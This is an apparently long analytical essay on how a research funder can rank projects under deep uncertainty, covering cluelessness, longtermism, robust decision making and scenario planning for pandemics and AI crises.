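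Vivid events can also narrow the range of threats that planners prepare for. The American government drew up 15 scenarios for emergency planning in the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of them concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities away from other threats.

A good story may attract money in the same way. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in August 2014 and gave $10 million for research on AI safety five months later. That doesn't prove the book caused the gift, or that the money was badly spent. But a vague danger probably would not have attracted it, and how easily donors can picture a danger is weak evidence of its size.

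A small group may also find it hard to notice its own assumptions. Many of the people who worked on AI risk in the 2010s read the same essays, applied to the same donors and reviewed one another's drafts, so their agreement was weak evidence. Sarma and colleagues recommend that outsiders test the influential models of AI progress as severely as climate models are tested. They also want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

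Hundreds of papers from outside the small group that made RCP8.5 repeated the error, so independence isn't enough by itself. Hausfather and colleagues blame part of this on poor communication between the energy modellers who write the scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. A climate scientist could check every equation in a paper and still not know whether its coal forecast made sense. The new scenarios had more review, including an advisory group of about 80 people and two further rounds open to other scientists. The director could likewise ask someone who understands mining costs to read the legal scholar's proposal.

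### When publication changes the outcome

A scenario can affect its own chances of coming true. The sociologist Robert Merton's classic example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, as he called it, was a run on a bank. If people believe a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails. With a self-defeating prophecy, people take the warning seriously and prevent the outcome.

Self-defeating warnings are easy to misjudge. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance if nobody acts, and publishing the scenario leads governments to cut that to 20%. Four times out of five the disaster won't happen, and critics may call the warning a false alarm. Recording both estimates in advance would at least let them see that the second one applied. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise forecasters to estimate how the future would change under different policies, because a single probability doesn't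 show a government whether a particular action would help.

RCP8.5 may have made its own frightening projections slightly less likely to come true by increasing support for climate policy. But much of what made solar power cheap happened before RCP8.5 was published in 2011. Hausfather and colleagues point to American research in the 1950s and 1970s and to German and Japanese subsidies in the 1990s and 2000s. Much of the remaining fall in cost came from China's later investments, which China had industrial reasons to make.

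Warnings about AI may have been partly self-fulfilling. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and mattered to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed telling this to one of his fiercest critics, so his account is weak evidence. It is still plausible, because anyone who argues that superintelligence would give its owner enormous power also gives people a reason to build it.

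Forecasts could do the same today. Sarma and colleagues say that models of AI progress increasingly shape expectations and investment. Investors who read that AI will soon automate research may pay for the computers that make this possible, and governments that read it may rush to overtake their rivals.

The asteroid grant carries this risk too. If the legal scholar shows that the first company to arrive could keep everything, both a treaty negotiator and the companies may see a reason to hurry. The director could ask the scholar to begin with rules that would remove the advantage of arriving first, so that he has them ready to propose when he publicises the danger.

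### Who gets the credit?

Measuring what a scenario achieved requires knowing what would have happened without it. Hausfather and colleagues face this problem when they estimate how much climate policy and clean technology have reduced the warming expected by 2100, because the answer depends on the baseline. Comparing the Medium scenario with RCP8.5 suggests a reduction of 1.7°C. Comparing it with the average published scenario without new climate policy suggests only 0.7°C, since that average reached about 3.5°C and Medium reaches 2.8°C in their calculation. They accept that nobody can know the true figure.

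The influence of an idea is even harder to measure. 80,000 Hours reports that Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk after writing *The Precipice*, and contributed to a UN report that called for AI regulation and new international institutions. It describes these proposals as in keeping with Ord's research, but this doesn't show that his research shaped them. Officials could have got the same ideas elsewhere, or invited him because they already agreed with him.

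Research on AI welfare also has several possible causes. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, publicly claimed that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, which made the question famous independently of FHI. Philosophers had also been writing about machine consciousness for decades. If companies would have taken up the subject in 2028 anyway, Bostrom and Shulman deserve credit only for bringing that work forward by a few years. Those years could still matter a lot if companies are now forming habits that will be hard to change.

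80,000 Hours, which wants more people to do this research, refers readers to FHI's own retrospective for further examples of influence. The successes highlighted in such a list can be accurate, but the director also needs to know how many research agendas were tried. Five successes from six agendas would be an excellent result, while five from fifty would be much less impressive. People remember Bostrom's book, but few ask what became of the roadmap for copying brains. Researchers usually drop an agenda quietly, so MIRI's public admission of failure was unusual.

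Critics also select their examples. RCP8.5 and the influenza plan are famous because they went wrong, whereas plans that work rarely prompt an inquiry, so these two cases can't show how often scenarios mislead a field.

A better test would follow up every project in a group, including the forgotten ones. Cairns and Wright, in *Making scenario interventions matter*, cite a review of 23 scenario projects carried out with local communities between 2003 and 2014. The reviewers found evidence of effects more than a year after completion in only two. These projects were meant to help communities plan, not to choose research topics, and some may have had effects that nobody recorded. Cairns and Wright conclude only that confirmation of lasting benefits is limited.

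They are less cautious about the Mont Fleur scenarios, a much-praised exercise on South Africa's future after apartheid. They question its long-term benefit because the country later fell in international rankings for corruption and happiness. But South Africa might have done worse without the exercise, and a few scenarios could hardly determine how a country fared.

Cairns and Wright say that a proper judgement would require reviewing many projects a decade or more after they ended. The director can make such a review possible for her own foundation by writing down, when she approves a grant, which decision the research should affect, who should use it, and by when. She should keep the same record for the best applications she rejects, because some of those researchers will find money elsewhere and others won't. In ten years, someone who had no part in the choices could compare the two groups,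 including the forgotten projects.

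## Can research be justified by effects nobody can foresee?

A review in ten years could help the director learn whether anyone had used the research she funded, but not whether it had made the world better, because a grant's consequences continue for as long as there is anyone to be affected. Some philosophers argue that she has no reasonable basis for judging whether those consequences are good or bad in total, a problem they call cluelessness. If they are right, a ranking based on the far future gives her no reason to fund one project over another, even if the scenario behind it comes true.

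### Ignorance that cancels out

The director is used to ordinary uncertainty. She doesn't know whether anyone will mine an asteroid by 2050, but she can put the chance at 30% and use that figure to compare grants. If she were clueless, she couldn't honestly give a probability, or even say which of two grants had better prospects.

*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) asks when we are that ignorant of an act's effects. Suppose someone stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children some of them conceive, and everything those children do is an effect of stopping. Such effects don't die away over time, and they don't reliably cancel out. If an act has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to be worth plus or minus one unit, the total will be about 80 units away from zero on average. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident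 that helping her made history go better.

It still makes sense to help the lady cross. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. If we give both stories the same probability, they cancel out when we compare expected values, and her safe crossing decides the matter. Greaves calls such cases simple and thinks they are harmless. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) retells one in which a boy in Passau pulled another boy, reportedly Adolf Hitler, out of the Danube. The rescuer had no reason to think this boy more likely than any other drowning child to become a dictator.

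The argument relies on a principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. The principle contradicts itself if used carelessly. Someone who knows only that a book's cover has a single colour could give red a probability of one half, because the cover is either red or not, but she could also give it one tenth, because she can think of ten colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, since the statistics of medical trials depend on one. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects her distinction between simple and complex cases. If the paper is right, cluelessness is a problem even for trivial acts.

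### Research that could help either side

In a complex case, the director has some reason to expect the long-run effects of a grant to be much better than those of refusing it, some reason to expect them to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out mosquito nets. Saving children may enlarge the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. The arguments aren't symmetrical, so the director can't simply assign each side a probability of 50% and ignore them.

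A lot of research has this structure. Suppose a virologist studies which mutations would let a virus escape existing vaccines. Vaccine makers could use the results to prepare for those mutations, but a terrorist could use them to make a virus more dangerous. Knowing how quickly vaccine makers would respond barely helps us estimate how many terrorists have the skill to do this. Similarly, a better safety test for AI might prevent a dangerous launch, or it might make a company confident enough to launch sooner, hastening the transition that the researchers wanted to make safer.

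The legal scholar's grant has effects of both kinds. The director can ignore the fact that hiring him will change which trains he catches and therefore, eventually, who is born. But she has specific reasons to fear that his paper might start a race for the asteroids, so she has to take that possibility into account.

Greaves isn't sure how serious the problem is. Decisions about going to war, having children or giving up caffeine have the same structure, and most people make them without despair. Perhaps a rational person just settles on her probabilities and acts on them. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, notes that Greaves takes this reply seriously while Mogensen calls it naive. Lewis's title suggests another description, on which the director has a best guess, but a fragile one that more thought could easily overturn. If that is the whole problem, she should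 think longer where doing so takes little effort, then act on her best guess.

### When neither grant is better

Mogensen thinks nobody knows enough to justify a single probability, so he represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability estimates, each compatible with the evidence. He considers the maximality rule, under which one option beats another only if it has the higher expected value on every estimate in the set.

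As an invented example, suppose funding the virologist is worth 30 units on one reasonable estimate and −10 on another, while refusing is worth 0 on both. Under the rule, neither choice is better, but they aren't tied either. If they were, one extra unit of benefit from funding would make funding better. Here it changes the figures to 31 and −9, and neither choice is better still.

Mogensen applies the rule to the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, and concludes that an impartial donor could reasonably choose either, although nearly everyone would say that the first does more good. The first spends about $4,500 for each young child's life it saves, according to a 2018 estimate, and the second spends about $7,500 on average to grant a sick child's wish. But Bostrom has calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth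 at least a hundred million lives. Make-A-Wish therefore does more good on any estimate in which the malaria charity's bed nets raise that risk very slightly, and Mogensen doesn't think the evidence excludes every such estimate.

Projects aimed directly at the far future have the same problem. Mogensen says that there is no good evidence that they achieve their ultimate aims, and that none is coming, because nobody can observe results over such long periods.

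He admits that the maximality rule can let someone pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose a person's probabilities for an event range from 10% to 80%. One bet pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and costs $10 if it does, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, but each has an expected loss on some estimate in the range, so the rule allows the person to refuse both when they are offered one after the other. The director can avoid a similar mistake by judging her grants together. A grant to the virologist and another for detecting engineered viruses might be worth making as a pair on every estimate, even if the first alone is not.

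Mogensen appeals to intuition to argue that reasonable estimates are so widely spread, and he doesn't claim to have proved it. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct, but he lacks a decision theory that supports them without understating how little anyone knows.

### Possibilities that nobody has considered

Mogensen's donor can at least list the possibilities. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that real donors can't, because some futures have never occurred to anyone and donors can describe others only roughly. "AI takes over", for example, covers both a universe full of paperclips and one in which the AI leaves humans 1% of everything within reach.

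The director could group everything she hasn't thought of together and assume that it affects all her grants equally. DiGiovanni objects that the possibilities people think of are a biased sample. People who want to act tend to notice reasons for acting, and they pick up many of their ideas from the same few conversations and essays. Each new discovery should also change her view of what remains undiscovered, but by an amount she can't specify. For example, a supporter of rights for digital minds might learn that public sympathy could help a hostile AI take over. The supporter would then have to guess how many more such surprises there are, and whether they count for or against those rights.

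DiGiovanni says that a project must aim at an outcome better than the alternative, and must bring that outcome closer without doing greater damage elsewhere. His example is AI control, research into preventing AI systems with bad goals from doing harm. He supposes that this work could lower the chance that AI permanently takes over from humans by as much as two percentage points, or raise it by as much as one, since it might make companies complacent. He says that he made up his numbers, and that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. The project is good on some values in his ranges and bad on others, so he concludes that impartial concern for everyone, at all times, gives no reason either to choose it or to reject it.

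This depends on how wide the ranges should be. Greaves and MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, doubt that any reasonable estimate puts work on AI risk as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100. The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* drew further objections in August 2026. *The Train to Arbitraryland* points out that people trust their best guess about some decisions, and that it is unclear where they should stop. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* notes that DiGiovanni's standard is the verdict of a better-informed evaluator, which people might reach indirectly, just as a patient can reasonably follow a doctor's advice without understanding the disease.

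The missing boundary matters to the director because many of her decisions lie near it. She might trust her judgement about how a treaty would affect governments over 30 years but have no view about its effects in the year 1,000,000.

### Do the effects last?

Even if the director knows the direction of a grant's effect, that effect could still fade. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* compares a project meant to make a lasting difference with one that does good soon. In the version in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, $1 million can go either to health programmes in the developing world, where it yields 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health), or to research to prevent pandemics that could destroy civilisation.

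Tarsney's model allows for later events that cancel the difference. If the research saves civilisation, another catastrophe might still destroy it in the year 2900. If it fails and humanity dies out, another civilisation might eventually take its place, so that the failure matters less. The expected value of the research is then roughly

p × ∫ v(t) e<sup>−rt</sup> dt

Here p is how much the research raises the probability of the better state, v(t) is how much better that state is in year t, and r is the yearly chance of a cancelling event. To estimate v(t), Tarsney needs figures for the value of civilisation on Earth and around each star it settles, the date settlement starts, and the speed at which it spreads.

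If the effect has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being cancelled each year, it lasts 1,000 years on average and has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years.

| Yearly chance of a cancelling event | Average duration | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 years | 37% | 0.004% | practically never |
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
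| 0.0001 | 10,000 years | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.000001 | 1 million years | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

An effect that fades in this way can still be worth a lot. Suppose civilisation stays the same size and produces 10 billion healthy years of life every year. At 0.001, saving it is worth 10 billion × 1,000, or 10 trillion healthy years. The pandemic research then does as much good as the health programme if $1 million raises the chance of survival by one in a billion, a change too small for anyone to detect. If the research lowered the chance by the same amount, it would do as much harm as the health programme does good. The longer an effect lasts, the more important it is to know whether the research helps or harms.

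Growth makes the result depend heavily on the most optimistic assumptions. Tarsney has one model in which civilisation keeps a constant size and another in which it spreads through space, so that its value eventually grows with the cube of time. The integral is proportional to 1/r with constant size and to 1/r⁴ with cubic growth, so under cubic growth dividing r by 100 multiplies the value by 100 million. Suppose the director is 99.9% sure that r is 0.001 and assigns the remaining 0.1% probability to r being 0.00001. The unlikely possibility then contributes about 9% of the expected value with constant size and more than 99.99% with cubic growth.

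In a talk on the paper, Tarsney said that the case for focusing on the long run mostly survives his test, but that much of the expected value may come from tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Someone who won't base a decision on such probabilities needs a more ordinary reason to expect the effects to last.

Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, holds that nobody can justifiably believe that an action available today will have a non-negligible good effect in a billion years or more. One of his arguments is that if an action has any chance of producing infinitely many good and bad effects, its expected value includes an infinite gain and an infinite loss, and adding a finite benefit changes nothing. The same reasoning would cancel the good of saving a drowning child, so it can't be a special objection to long-term projects. Schwitzgebel concludes that the usual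 expected-value calculations fail unless people discount distant consequences.

His second argument is a strong form of cluelessness. He thinks people can't even know that a nuclear war or human extinction would be more likely to have bad effects than good ones a billion years later. Survivors of a nuclear war might, for instance, become much more careful. His third argument grants that someone might guess the direction correctly, but says the chance of success becomes negligible as uncertainties accumulate.

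Schwitzgebel argued in an earlier essay, which *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) answers point by point, that humanity couldn't survive a million years at a risk of 1% per century. If the risk stays at 1%, the chance of surviving that long is indeed about 2 in 10<sup>44</sup>. But as in Thorstad's model, even a small chance of a safer period changes the result. If there is a 1% chance that the risk soon falls to one in a million per century, the chance of surviving a million years is about 1%.

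Schwitzgebel accepted much of Ord's practical advice on avoiding catastrophe, and objected only to justifying it by events a million years away. His argument does not count against a grant that would be worth making for its effects over the next 200 years. The legal scholar's project might meet that test if mining begins this century, but a study of how to divide distant galaxies would not.

### What if a transition makes the effects permanent?

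MacAskill replies to the worry that effects fade by arguing that a transition could bring lock-in. AI might enforce a constitution indefinitely, and rulers might no longer die of old age. In Tarsney's terms, lock-in would sharply reduce the yearly chance of an event that cancels the effect. If that chance fell to one in a million, an effect would have a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 years.

The possibility of lock-in gives the director a way to rank projects, because research that can affect what becomes permanent would be worth far more than research whose effects fade. This ranking only works in scenarios where lock-in comes soon and what gets locked in is still undecided. She also has to know which arrangements would be good to lock in, and whether her grant makes them more likely. If she is wrong about either, the harm will also be permanent.

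Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* examines how much people can still affect whether humanity flourishes. Someone who gives humanity a 10% chance of flourishing might think the outcome depends on what people do now. Or she might be about 90% sure that humanity is doomed not to flourish, and think that otherwise flourishing is almost guaranteed. On that second view, little that anyone does will change the outcome.

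The size of the difference depends on how effort changes the chance of flourishing. Suppose a project raises the odds of flourishing by a tenth. If the chance is 10%, the project adds about 0.9 percentage points. If there is instead a 90% probability that the true chance is 1% and a 10% probability that it is 91%, the average is still 10%, but the project adds less than 0.2 points on average. On the numbers in the Forethought note, wide uncertainty of this kind makes work on flourishing look about half as promising. That is a reason to rank work on survival higher, but it won't usually change which comes first, because the estimates for the two kinds of work often differ by much more than a factor of two.

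### Keeping options open

The director could also pay for things that are useful whatever happens, such as trained people, good data or better ways of making decisions. Her successors could then choose projects when they know more. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100. Funding it now has an expected value of zero. If later evidence correctly shows which it is 60% of the time, and her successors fund the project only when the evidence favours it, the expected value is 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 10.

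Waiting has no value if the evidence is no more informative than a coin toss. So this reply assumes that the uncertainty will shrink before the decision is made, and that people who share her aims will still have the power to act. A fast transition might satisfy neither condition.

Capacity also isn't neutral. A government can use better forecasting tools to avoid a war or to win one, and a researcher whom the director trains in AI safety may later help a company build more powerful systems. The reply therefore favours grants that leave more choices open over those that close them, but it doesn't say whether to train lawyers or virologists. (Looking for choices that do acceptably well in many scenarios is a related approach, but it can't allow for scenarios that nobody has thought of.)

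### Developing protection before danger

Bostrom's idea of differential technological development deals more directly with research that could advance either a danger or the protection against it. Suppose anyone with a small laboratory will be able to make a dangerous virus from 2035, and good protection will arrive in 2040. If each year in between carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 10%. A project that brings the protection forward by three years cuts this to about 4%. But if the same findings also bring the virus forward by four years, the gap grows from five years to six, and the total risk rises to about 11%. The director has to judge whether the project speeds up protection more than it speeds up the danger, but she doesn't have to estimate everything that follows from faster biology.

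A research funder can often judge how much a project would help an attacker. Filters that remove viruses from the air in offices and schools would help very little, while a list of mutations that defeat vaccines might help a lot. So she can rank the filters above the list, and perhaps fund the virologist compiling it only if he shares his results privately with vaccine makers. Judging AI research is harder, because a technique that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Protection can also encourage people to take more risks, as DiGiovanni fears with AI control.

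The approach assumes that people can identify the danger in advance and will use the protection once they have it. It ranks projects that address the same danger, but gives no way to compare projects that address different ones, such as air filters and space law. It also doesn't resolve Schwitzgebel's doubt that avoiding the catastrophe will turn out to be good in a billion years.

### Setting aside what one can't judge

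The last reply is to leave out the effects we are clueless about and decide on the rest. DiGiovanni's *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025) explores this kind of approach. If the director has no idea whether malaria nets make the world better in 10,000 years, but knows that they save children now, saving those children seems a good enough reason to pay for the nets.

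Her conclusion can depend heavily on how she groups the effects. Suppose she knows that the virologist's list of mutations would help vaccine makers, but can't tell how much it would help terrorists. If she considers the two separately and sets aside the help to terrorists because she can't judge it, publishing the list looks entirely good. If she instead groups effects by date, the help to vaccine makers and to terrorists over the next ten years falls into one group, and she may be unable to judge the total. The idea of setting effects aside gives her no basis for choosing between these groupings. At the least, she shouldn't leave out a harm while counting the benefit that comes from the same finding.

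With a sensible division, this reply restores a ranking without assuming which scenario is coming, but that ranking no longer depends on the far future. The labour economist would probably come first, and the legal scholar would have to show how his research would help the governments that people alive today will live under.

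## How can research be chosen when no scenario can be trusted?

The director can't say how likely each scenario is, but she could still consider the long run by looking for a robust choice, one that does acceptably well across many scenarios even if it is best in none.

In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 well-known commentators what American life would be like in the 1990s. One foresaw that most businesses would communicate electrically, while another expected three hours to count as a long day's work. Some of the commentators turned out to be broadly right, but as Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) point out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, nobody in 1893 could have known which ones. Someone planning for the 1990s would have done better to test a plan against all 74 essays than to base it on one.

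### Searching for the future that breaks a plan

The three RAND researchers call their method robust decision making. It has five steps:

1. Propose several options.
2. Work out how each would do in a large number of different futures, by the standards of people who want different things.
3. Take the most promising option and search for futures in which it fails.
4. Revise it to cope with those futures, then search again.
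5. Describe the risks that remain in any futures the chosen option still can't handle.

A computer does most of the searching. People are good at inventing plans but bad at following long chains of cause and effect. When they play out a plan in their heads, they usually follow no more than three factors through six changes.

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on the question of how the world economy could keep growing through the 21st century without ruining the environment. They scored each policy by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available policy in the same future.

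The analysis started with 16 fixed policies, which reduced pollution per unit of output at different speeds in rich and poor countries. Slightly faster cuts did well in almost every future if only well-being in the rich countries counted. Once the environment and the rest of the world counted too, they did badly wherever the economy grew much faster than technology got cleaner. A crash programme did better in those futures, but it wasted money in futures where the problem would mostly have gone away without it. Each of the 16 policies failed badly by at least one standard in a wide range of futures.

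The slight speed-up would have looked robust in a test of only three scenarios. It did well in simplified versions of the Global Scenario Group's three classes of scenario, Conventional Worlds, Barbarization and Great Transitions. But a few small changes to the assumptions behind Barbarization made it fail catastrophically.

The researchers then tried policies that could adapt. In one, governments set a target for pollution and adjusted their measures every year to meet it. Using the computer, the researchers found a future in which this also failed, because cutting pollution in poor countries cost about ten times as much as it had in the past. The environment in that future could also absorb nearly ten times the current pollution, so governments wrecked poor countries' economies to prevent damage that wouldn't have happened.

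The next version had a safety valve that relaxed the target whenever meeting it would cost more than 1% of a region's output. This policy had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures. In the worst of them, unchecked pollution caused waves of epidemics, and even the best available policy turned out badly.

The computer spread the futures across the range of assumptions without regard to how likely they were, so the result doesn't mean the policy has a 2% chance of failing. Lempert and colleagues bring in probabilities only at this last stage, when they ask how likely the 51 bad futures would have to be for another policy to become the better choice. Politicians can then debate that one probability rather than dozens of expert estimates.

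They offered all this as a demonstration and made no policy recommendations, because their model of the world was very simple. It left out education and scientific research, for example, so no one could have used it to decide how much research to fund.

### Choosing from the table without probabilities

The director can apply the same idea to her three projects: rules for a fast transition, recovery after collapse, and better collective decision tools. In a fast transition, the best choice is the rules, worth 100. The decision tools are worth only 40 there, so their regret is 60. The table below gives the regret of each project in each scenario, and adds an option in which she splits the budget equally between recovery and the decision tools. (The split assumes that half the money achieves half as much.)

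| Option | Regret in a fast transition | Regret in a slow transition | Regret in a collapse | Largest regret | Worst outcome | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0 | 30 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 36 |
| Recovery | 100 | 35 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 23 |
| Decision tools | 60 | 0 | 190 | 190 | 10 | 37 |
| Half recovery, half decision tools | 80 | 17.5 | 95 | 95 | 20 | 30 |

If she must choose one project and wants to minimise her largest regret, she should fund recovery, although it has the lowest expected value. If she wants the best worst-case outcome, she should fund the decision tools, because they achieve at least 10 in every scenario.

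The split is better than recovery alone on both largest regret and expected value. Its worst outcome, 20, is also better than that of any single project. But its expected value is 7 units below that of the decision tools, so the director gives up about a fifth of her expected results to avoid a very bad outcome. Splitting would look worse if half a project achieved nothing, as might happen with half a vaccine trial, and better if the first half of the money produced most of the benefit.

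She can also change the projects themselves. The decision tools do badly after a collapse, perhaps because they need working computers. Suppose the developers also made a printed version. The extra work might lower the project's value from 40 to 35 in both kinds of transition, while the printed version raised it from 10 to 60 in a collapse. The largest regret would then fall from 190 to 140, and the expected value would rise from 37 to 37.5. So even someone who trusts her probabilities can benefit from looking for the scenario in which a project fails.

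### What replaces the probabilities?

Under these rules, the director still has to judge which scenarios matter, but she does so when she chooses a rule and draws up the list.

If she leaves collapse off the list, the largest regrets become 30 for the rules, 60 for the decision tools and 100 for recovery, so the rules now rank first and recovery last. Including collapse therefore changes which project gets the grant, whether she thinks its chance is 10% or one in a million.

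The choice also depends on how she measures regret. Lempert and colleagues suggest that people may care more about missing out on $100 when they could have had $200 than when they could have had $1 million. On that view, she should divide each regret by the best result available in that scenario. The decision tools then do best, with a largest regret of 95%. The rules and recovery each have a largest regret of 100%, because each achieves nothing in one of the scenarios.

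Even a project that she doesn't fund can change the ranking. Suppose someone proposes a fourth project worth 230 in a fast transition and nothing otherwise. Recovery then falls 230 short of the best project in a fast transition, while the decision tools never fall more than 190 short in any scenario. The decision tools now rank above recovery, although nobody has learned anything new about either.

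The statistician Leonard Savage, who described the rule of minimising the largest regret, also listed several of its faults. The rule can give far too much weight to an unlikely disaster. When a group uses it, an opinion counts the same whether one person holds it or a hundred do, and people can change the result by lying about what they expect. For example, an applicant who wants money for recovery research only has to insist that collapse stays on the list of scenarios and exaggerate how much the research would help.

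Lempert and colleagues try to limit these faults by letting people debate the scenarios that determine the result and remove any that prove implausible. They would rather include some impossible futures at first than leave out an important one. This is sensible as long as somebody checks the scenarios afterwards, because a single absurd one can otherwise determine the result.

The director can ask how likely collapse would have to be to change her mind. If a slow transition remains twice as likely as a fast one, recovery has a higher expected value than the decision tools once the chance of collapse passes about 16%. If she funds the tools alone, she is betting that the chance is lower. She may find it easier to judge whether collapse is above or below that threshold than to give every scenario an exact probability.

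### Setting research priorities during a pandemic

In early 2021, GloPID-R, a coalition of 29 research funders, had to decide what to study next about COVID-19 and future pandemics. *Medical and Social Scientists as Strategic Advisors*, by Paparella, Elahi and colleagues, describes how eight of the coalition's scientific advisers used the Oxford Scenario Planning Approach, which does not assign probabilities to scenarios. The advisers included scientists from the World Health Organization (WHO), the African Academy of Sciences and the vaccine funder CEPI.

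They had only a few weeks and could not travel, so they used interviews, surveys and three online workshops of three hours each. From almost 50 factors that might shape the world up to 2030, they chose two to organise the scenarios: whether countries would collaborate closely on research, and whether climate change would be strongly linked to infectious disease. They placed three scenarios along these two axes, then worked backwards from 2030 to decide what funders should do between 2021 and 2023.

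The advisers started from the WHO's existing list of research topics and asked what GloPID-R should fund in each scenario. They looked for priorities shared by at least two of the three scenarios. They then sorted their recommendations into research worth funding in any scenario, research whose priority depended on the scenario, and large "moonshot" projects.

Three concerns ran through the whole exercise:

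- Poorer countries needed suitable rights to data and intellectual property.
- Each country ran its own funding process on its own timetable, which fragmented the research and made results hard to compare.
- The coalition could recruit members from regions with growing young populations, where governments might invest more in scientific education.

Some of the advisers felt that another method might not have revealed these concerns. This is weak evidence for the method, because several of the people who wrote the account took part in the exercise or ran it, and nobody gave the same question to a second group without scenarios. The first concern was also already public, since governments were arguing about vaccine patents at the World Trade Organization. The exercise shows that busy scientists can produce research priorities in a few weeks without agreeing on a forecast, but it is unknown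 whether those priorities were better than a committee's usual list.

### Rating what governments could do in an AI crisis

Mengesha and colleagues used a more systematic method, but to rank government capabilities rather than research. They considered four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks.

The paper uses three yes-or-no questions for each kind of crisis and looks for a scenario to fit every combination of answers, to avoid choosing only scenarios that come easily to mind. For biological threats, the questions are whether someone intended the harm, whether that person was authorised to use the AI, and whether only a few people had access to it. Three questions give eight combinations, so four kinds of crisis would give 32 scenarios. The paper gives the actual number as 28 in one place and 29 in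 another.

The researchers then asked whether each capability would be needed in a scenario, whether a government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rated how well it would work and how much harm it would do. From these ratings they ranked the capabilities under five rules, which counted the scenarios in which a capability would:

- help without serious side effects;
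- change the course of the crisis;
- help at no cost except money and effort;
- help and have no substitute;
- help and have no substitute in the very worst scenarios.

Organising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. If that result holds up, a government could start on both before choosing a rule. The exception was the rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of the crisis. Organising institutions met this standard in 4% of scenarios, whereas cutting off AI systems already in use met it in 32%, more than any other capability.

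The agreement among the other four rules is less significant because they share one of their main tests, which a capability passes if it is at least partly effective. The one rule that requires a major effect gives a different ranking.

The data are also very thin. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a panel of experts. Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the ranking as tentative and present it mainly to show how the method works. They also recognise that leaving out probabilities doesn't make the method neutral, because the choice of scenarios acts as a hidden set of weights. For instance, when several scenarios fitted the same combination of answers, they chose the most severe one.

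Governments probably couldn't improvise most of these capabilities, which may be the most useful result for a research funder. All but one of the 13 generally needed preparation, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once. If this is right, research on one missing capability might achieve little until somebody supplies the others, so the funder should check which capabilities are already in place before funding research on another.

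### Knowing when to change course

Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave open when a government should invest in each capability. For that, the director can turn to the largely AI-drafted RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, which advises decision-makers to agree in advance on triggers for reassessing their plans. Two examples are AI completing multi-week software projects without human help and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume a slow transition. The report offers these thresholds as examples and doesn't test them.

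The evidence that should prompt action depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, since a model that could help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Support for innovation should continue regardless of the forecasts. Policies for workers can respond to actual job losses and wages, but governments need years to build retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance, so the labour economist's research would have to come before the job losses, even if most of the spending came after them.

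In Assumption-Based Planning, an older method that inspired Lempert and colleagues, planners use "signposts", observations that indicate a need to change course. A signpost is useful only if enough time remains to act on it. Suppose the rules for a fast transition take three years to write, and the director expects to need them two years after AI first completes those software projects. If she uses that event as her signpost and waits for it before starting, the rules will be a year late. She could choose an earlier signpost or pay for the first year of work now. Paying for the first year would cost more than waiting, but much less than funding the whole project for a transition that may never happen.

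Sarma and colleagues warn against making the response to a trigger automatic. AI has already passed professional examinations and reached near-perfect scores on tests that their designers expected to stay difficult for years, yet no single achievement changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what it means once AI crosses it. But a trigger that only obliges someone to reconsider is easy to ignore. The director could name the person who will check each signpost, set a date for the check, and require a written reason if the foundation decides to change nothing.

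### What a robust choice can miss

Projects that seem useful in every scenario can be bland. Sarma and colleagues recommend technical expertise, better tests of AI, systems for tracking its progress, and forums for international coordination. Almost nobody would object to these, which may be why they appear on so many lists. They also aren't fully robust, because Sarma and colleagues admit that many of their preparations might not be ready in time if AI reaches human level by 2029.

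An applicant can also make a project look robust by describing it so vaguely that no scenario could count against it. The director should ask the applicant to name a scenario in which the work would be useless. Someone who has thought about the project should be able to do so.

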